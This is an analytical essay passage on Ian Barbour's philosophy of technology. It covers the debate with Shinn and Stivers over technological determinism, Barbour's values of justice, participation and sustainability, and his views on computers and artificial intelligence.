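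David Kipnis, a psychologist whom Barbour discusses among the critics of technology, is harder to classify. Kipnis argues that people who control a technology gain power over others and come to look down on them. One of his examples is automation, which gave engineers and managers more power over workers who no longer needed special skills. Barbour makes nearly the same point with the spinning mule but presents it as a contextualist argument.

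Other writers also treat the two questions as one. *Looking into the AI Mirror*, an article from the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America (ELCA), places philosophies of technology on a range from optimism to pessimism. It describes the optimists as allowing nearly unlimited human agency and Heidegger, its leading pessimist, as allowing very little. The article finds a middle position in the work of Egbert Schuurman, a Dutch engineer and philosopher. Barbour counts Schuurman as a contextualist but complains that Schuurman gives few examples of what a better technology would be like.

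Contextualists are missing from the table because they do not judge technology as a whole to be good or bad. They agree with Florman, Jonas and Borgmann that people can direct it. But someone could hold that technology's effects are mixed and depend on the social setting, and also that nobody controls technology as a whole. Barbour's typology has no category for this position, which two of his respondents came close to holding.

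### The power boats on Puget Sound

Barbour's chapter lists Shinn among the contextualists. In his response, however, Shinn described a minority of Americans, mostly unemployed and often homeless, who do not fit into the system. He asked how far "our form of technology" was responsible and answered that nobody knows exactly. He wrote that he had long resisted Ellul's determinism but found Ellul "more persuasive, more threatening, than I wish".

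Stivers made the case in more detail, writing that "the sum of individual masteries does not add up to total mastery." Most of the waterbirds that winter on Puget Sound fly north around April. In May the power boats appear, one by one, and drive away the birds that remain. The manufacturers want a profit, the boaters want a certain kind of recreation, and both act freely. Yet nobody, at least at the community level, chose to chase the birds away or to let the boats' wash weaken the banks of the bay.

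Stivers accepts most of Barbour's view, including the claim that special interests promote particular technologies, and he admits that something can be done about boats. But he thinks the problem would then be power lawn mowers or chain saws. He also sees an irony in trying to master technology as a whole, because more control means more of the technical reasoning that Ellul feared.

Shinn gives another example in a discussion of human needs. People of his age had grandparents who lived without a telephone and did not miss it, but by the 1990s a family without one was likely to be "economically dysfunctional". Each household decided for itself to get a telephone, without anyone deciding that telephones should become a necessity.

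Barbour agreed with Ellul that interconnected technologies are more powerful together than any one of them alone and are extremely difficult to redirect. But he blamed this on the political institutions in which large technologies are embedded, such as corporate lobbying and campaign contributions, rather than on anything inherent in technology. He cited appropriate technology movements as evidence that values and institutions influence which technologies people use. He also asked Stivers whether working for laws to protect old-growth forests did not imply that Stivers felt able to resist. That summer, The Ellul Forum's *Ian Barbour on Religion, Science, and Technology* (1996) included an essay by Richard Deitrich on Ellul and Barbour.

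Stivers had not claimed to be powerless, so the question about the forests does not address the argument. A person can help save a forest and still think that nobody controls the overall result. The appropriate technology movements do refute strict determinism, but Barbour concedes that only a minority of people practice these alternatives, which a milder determinist would also expect.

Barbour's main reply, about institutions, works well for public transit, where a coalition of lobbies blocked the legislation. It works less well for the boats, because their wakes would damage the banks even if every boater and manufacturer stayed out of politics. Puget Sound lacks a collective decision about the boats, and Barbour had the material for a better answer in his Gifford Lectures. They report the political scientist Victor Ferkiss's view that people can make and enforce some choices only collectively.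 Ferkiss's examples are laws on air and water pollution, which people resisted as infringements on free enterprise. Similarly, boaters acting one at a time cannot protect the bay, but a speed limit near the shore could. The boats therefore give no reason to think that technology has a logic of its own.

The objection about lawn mowers and chain saws is harder to answer. Legislators usually regulate one technology at a time, after someone has noticed its harm, and meanwhile people adopt others. Barbour hopes that technology assessment will catch problems earlier, but assessors can weigh only the effects they foresee. He reminds the optimists that no scientist anticipated the hole in the ozone layer, and such surprises are as much a problem for political foresight as for technical remedies.

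Barbour's distinction between technology and institutions also fits badly with his own definition, which counts social institutions as part of technology. On that definition, a power company is part of nuclear technology, just as a reactor is, so any momentum that comes from the company also comes from the technology.

This brings Barbour close to the mild determinists, who say that people could partly counteract the strong tendencies of technological systems if enough of them resisted. Barbour likewise says that citizens can be effective when enough of them are concerned. They still disagree about where the momentum comes from. If lobbying and campaign money are the main obstacle, reforming them should make technology noticeably easier to redirect, but if Stivers is right, even an honest legislature would still face harms that nobody had chosen.

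## Justice, participation and sustainability: why Barbour chose the third view

Even an honest legislature would have to decide which technologies to encourage and which to restrain. Barbour wanted such decisions to be based on all nine of his values, but above all on justice, participation and sustainability.

### What the three values mean

Justice, for Barbour, concerns who gets the benefits of a technology and who bears its burdens and risks. He relies on the American philosopher John Rawls, who argued that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. The Gifford Lectures' summary of the book describes Barbour as combining Rawls's theory with a broadly utilitarian ethics, which judges a policy by the total good it does. The combination is awkward because Rawls offered his theory as an alternative to utilitarianism, under which many small gains can outweigh severe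 harm to a few people. A toxic waste dump, for example, may save thousands of customers a little money while it poisons the people who live nearby. Barbour notes that most such dumps in the United States are in predominantly black and Hispanic communities.

His idea of basic needs eases the difficulty. He regards unequal access to the resources needed for food and health as an especially serious injustice, because these are "conditions for life itself". A planner who followed him would first protect the neighbors' health, then add up the other gains and losses.

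In the Gifford Lectures, Barbour calls participation, at work as well as in politics, the most important form of freedom. A machinist, for example, should have some say in how the factory automates, as well as a vote in elections. Ferkiss gives a reason to prefer this to the freedom of the marketplace. He thinks that when people understood freedom individualistically, it became "license for the economically powerful".

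Sustainability means using resources at a level that can continue for later generations, and Barbour treats it as a duty to them. In *Justice, Technology, and the Environment*, an essay from his 2002 book *Nature, Human Nature, and God*, he writes that people are living off "biological capital, not biological income". If a fleet catches fish faster than they breed, it leaves fewer to catch in later years. Politicians rarely look past the next election, and firms rarely look past this year's profits. Barbour finds a longer view in the Bible, where each generation holds the land in trust for the next.

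Barbour uses "sustainable" fairly narrowly. In the preface to the Gifford Lectures, he calls nuclear energy sustainable, though expensive and vulnerable to accidents and to the diversion of plutonium into weapons. This is consistent with his warnings about radioactive waste. He lists the sustainable use of resources and the protection of the environment as separate values, so a technology can be sustainable in his sense and still do lasting harm.

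The three values can also conflict. Barbour complained in 1996 that the 1994 congressional election had shown less concern for justice and the environment among citizens as well as politicians, but those citizens were participating, as he wanted them to. He hoped to change their minds through education, political coalitions and a more attractive picture of the good life, but his account of freedom gives him no grounds for overruling them if he fails to persuade them.

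### The World Council of Churches

The three values match the wording of a World Council of Churches program. In 1975 the Council's assembly in Nairobi declared that the churches should work for a just, participatory and sustainable society. In July 1979 the Council held a conference on faith, science and the future at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Shinn edited the plenary presentations, published as *Faith and science in an unjust world* (1980).

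Barbour's article *Justice, Participation and Sustainability at MIT* appeared in the Council's journal, *The Ecumenical Review*, in 1979, the same year as the conference. He probably took the grouping of the three values from the Council, although he names no source for it in the preface. The individual concerns were not new to him, since *Publications by Ian G. Barbour* lists his 1970 article on ecological ethics.

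The Council may also have influenced how Barbour framed the debate. His first chapter quotes a summary of its documents, according to which technological society should be "blessed" for meeting basic wants, "chastised" for encouraging inordinate ones, and "transformed until it serves communal wants". The three verbs correspond to the views of the optimists, the pessimists and Barbour himself. Shinn recalled that the Council's studies made him face people who saw the technology of the great powers as a conspiracy to keep their power. The presence of such people probably kept justice in the discussions of scarce resources.

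### Four reasons for the third view

Barbour chose the third view partly because of how the camps rank these values. Optimists will not let justice or environmental protection endanger economic goals, while contextualists care more about who benefits from economic growth than about how much there is. Like the contextualists, Barbour gives priority to justice and participation, and he adds the pessimists' concern for sustainability.

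These values alone do not lead to the third view, because someone could hold all three and still agree with Ellul that nobody can act on them. Barbour therefore adds four considerations, under the headings of the personal, politics, redirection and scale.

Under the first heading, Barbour mostly agrees with the pessimists. He admires them for defending individuality against standardization and bureaucracy, and he accepts that people can begin with their own way of life. In the 2002 essay he cites studies that found happiness correlated very little with income but highly with family life, friendship and satisfying work. If that is right, people in rich countries could consume less without being less happy. But he does not think the spiritual life requires giving up technology, and he calls for "technology of the right kind". This is a reason to reject the Amish solution of doing without cars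 and television, but not to prefer the contextualists to Borgmann, who also wanted people to select the technologies that support a good life.

Politics is more decisive. Barbour thinks the contextualists assume a "social conflict" model, in which groups with opposed interests struggle over technology. When the owners of a chemical plant and its neighbors want different things, neither experts nor customers can settle the conflict. Someone with authority over both sides has to decide, and Barbour wants the decision to be democratic.

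The argument works best within a country. Barbour admits that the world as a whole has no comparable democratic processes, and that transnational corporations and banks have more economic power than most national governments. He proposes including a wider range of participants in the World Trade Organization's deliberations and reforming the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. These remedies are modest, given that he thinks harms that cross borders are among those on which traditional ethics offers the least guidance.

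Barbour's call to redirect technology follows from the first two points. He wants people neither to accept its past course uncritically nor to reject technology as a whole. When he was writing, the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on arms. He thought that spending a quarter of this on sustainable agriculture, renewable energy, reforestation and family planning would dramatically improve the prospects for human welfare. The figure shows how much money could be redirected, but it is not evidence that governments would agree to redirect it.

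He gives a more encouraging case in a later lecture, Metanexus' *Religion, Technology and Globalization*. The internet's developers had military and governmental purposes, corporations then expanded it for their own benefit, and eventually dissidents in China and protest movements elsewhere took it up. A technology's original purposes evidently need not be permanent. But no legislature planned this outcome, so the case gives stronger support to Barbour's belief that people can turn a technology to new ends than to his belief that they will do so mainly through democratic politics.

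Under the last heading, scale, Barbour turns to appropriate technology. He blames large, centralized systems for most of the harm to people that the pessimists describe, and hopes that smaller systems can provide some of the same material benefits without that harm. Industrial nations developed their technology when capital and resources were abundant, so their machines save labor and use a lot of capital. Developing nations have plenty of labor and little capital, so they need inexpensive equipment that creates jobs in villages and small towns, which would also slow migration to the cities. Barbour expects such equipment to use more local materials and to let local people take part in decisions. He wants its designers to use the best available science, and he wants a mixture of large and intermediate scales rather than small technology everywhere.

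Justice, participation and sustainability are all reasons to favor appropriate technology, but small scale does not guarantee them. According to Barbour, a few wealthy people own most of the land in most of the Third World. A cheap, locally built machine could still belong to the largest landowner in the village, who would decide who used it. Appropriate technology would then depend on land reform, which is another political question.

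### The biblical reason

Barbour also thinks the contextualist position fits the Bible better than either alternative. He says the biblical outlook combines "celebration of human creativity and suspicion of human power". He sees technology directed to real needs as legitimate, and even as an expression of concern for others, since people can use their creativity to relieve hunger and disease. But he does not trust experts or corporations to direct it, because people abuse power and institutions rationalize their own interests. He extends this distrust to governments, labor unions and religious institutions.

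That suspicion could undermine his confidence in politics, since legislators have interests too. Barbour answers that there must always be "social controls over the controllers", which makes participation a safeguard as well as a freedom. If nobody is reliably disinterested, power is safer when many people share it.

Barbour links his position to the American theologian H. Richard Niebuhr's classification of historic Christian attitudes toward society. At one extreme, liberal theologians of the nineteenth century adapted to a society they considered basically good. At the other, monks, Mennonites and the Amish withdrew from one they considered basically sinful. Niebuhr placed most Christians in between. Roman Catholics who followed Aquinas sought a synthesis of Christianity and society, while Lutherans kept spiritual life separate from public life, where secular authority has to restrain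 sin. Calvinists, Anglicans and Methodists tried to transform society through Christian values, and Barbour sides with them.

Barbour expects Christians who favor accommodation to be optimistic about technology and those who withdraw from society to be pessimistic. But a Christian who rejects both extremes need not share Barbour's view. A Lutheran of the kind Niebuhr describes could agree that technology is an instrument of power and still expect politics only to restrain its worst uses. Anyone who hopes to redirect technology must also believe that public institutions can improve. Barbour defends that belief with historical examples, such as the abolition of slavery in most nations and the opportunities that women and minorities had gained in thirty years.

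Barbour did not expect people of other faiths to accept the biblical reason. He told Gerhart that in public policy debates Christians should appeal to values such as justice, freedom and environmental preservation, on which they can find common ground with Jews and others. His public case for the third view therefore has to rest on the four earlier considerations.

### How much is sustainable, and what do people need?

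Stivers accepted sustainability as a norm but thought Barbour had warned readers too little about it. In many cases nobody knows how much use an ecosystem can bear. Until recently, he wrote, scientists had done little work on the structure of forest soils, so they could not say what several generations of tree plantations would do to them. Groups also define the word to suit themselves. To the timber industry it means a constant supply of timber, to environmentalists the survival of ancient forests, and to politicians a term in office. Because a claim of sustainability can be proved wrong only in the distant future, the word makes excellent cover, and Stivers said that "sustainable forestry" had covered nearly every degrading practice in the forests of the Pacific Northwest in the twentieth century.

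Barbour agreed that the term "sustainability" was vague and that people could co-opt it, but he still thought it useful because it makes people consider long-term and unintended consequences, which most economic and political analyses leave out. He also pointed out that Stivers had written the book *The Sustainable Society* and still listed sustainability among the values to seek.

This defends the word "sustainability" as a way of raising a question, but Stivers's complaint was about the answers. A timber company and an environmental group can both look a century ahead and still disagree about whether to sustain the supply of wood or the forest. Participation would help somewhat, because it would stop the company from settling the definition alone, but it cannot help the people of the next century, who have the most at stake and cannot take part.

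Barbour wrote that, if population growth slows, the world has enough "for every need, but not for every greed". Shinn replied that needs are social constructions too. Moses and Socrates lived without refrigerators, but refrigeration becomes a need when millions of people live in cities far from their food. Music and flower gardens are even harder to classify. Shinn would choose beans over flowers if a child would otherwise die, but he asked whether anyone wanted a world without flowers. He also cited Fred Hirsch's argument that most people want to have more than their neighbors, but no technology can give everyone more than the average.

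Barbour conceded that the line between needs and luxuries varies with history and culture, which was why he wrote of basic needs in his chapter on human values. He said he could do without carnations grown for export on Colombian land that had once fed local people. He doubted that appeals to justice alone would reduce consumption in rich countries, and put more hope in an alternative image of the good life.

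His reply succeeds for food. A starving child's need does not depend on culture, even if the child's tastes do. The means of meeting a basic need can change while the need stays the same, as when people in cities need refrigeration to eat safely. Barbour could therefore keep his list of basic needs short and let each society work out what it takes to meet them. But many disputes about technology concern things that nobody needs to stay alive, and he has to find another argument for those.

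### The case of computers

In his preface, Barbour says that computers have low environmental impacts but raise major questions about meaningful work, unequal access to information, centralized decisions and artificial intelligence. Sustainability therefore matters little in judging computers, and justice and participation have to be the main criteria.

Women did most of the routine computer work in the offices of the time, as in the British industries that Barbour cites. Computerization had removed many middle-level jobs, so these women often could not advance. This is a question of justice, because the employer saved money while the clerks lost their prospects. In his later lecture, Barbour proposed severance pay, retraining and new job opportunities for displaced workers, but these measures would compensate people after managers had made the decision. By his own standard of participation,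 the clerks should also have had a say in which system the firm bought and how it divided the work.

Barbour argues for giving the "information-poor" access to computers because he sees computers and information as sources of social power, even though people can live without them. In Metanexus' text of his lecture, he adds that children in inner-city schools had far less access to computers than suburban children at a time when computer skills were a key to better jobs.

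Barbour later conceded to the optimists that new technologies are often expensive at first, but that mass production lowers their price and they spread through market forces alone. He added that public policy could speed this up, and praised a program of small loans for cell phones in 5,000 villages in Bangladesh. The gap in access to any one device may therefore close without political action, although the rich may have moved on to a newer device by then.

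Access also differs from control. A villager with a phone can call a buyer in the city but has no influence over the network or its prices. Similarly, an organization's head office can use a shared database to take over decisions that its branches used to make, or the branches can use it to decide more for themselves. The outcome depends on who sets up the system and for what purpose. This fits Barbour's view of technology, and it is why he asks about participation separately from access.

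Artificial intelligence worried Barbour for a different reason. As engineers build more intelligent computers, he wrote in the preface, we are "beginning to think of ourselves as nothing but information processors". He listed this among the signs that technological attitudes were spreading to all of life. Justice and participation would not remove the danger, because people could vote fairly on intelligent machines, share them equally, and still come to see themselves as machines. Here he was defending what he called the personal, and he was closer to Heidegger and Buber than to the contextualists.
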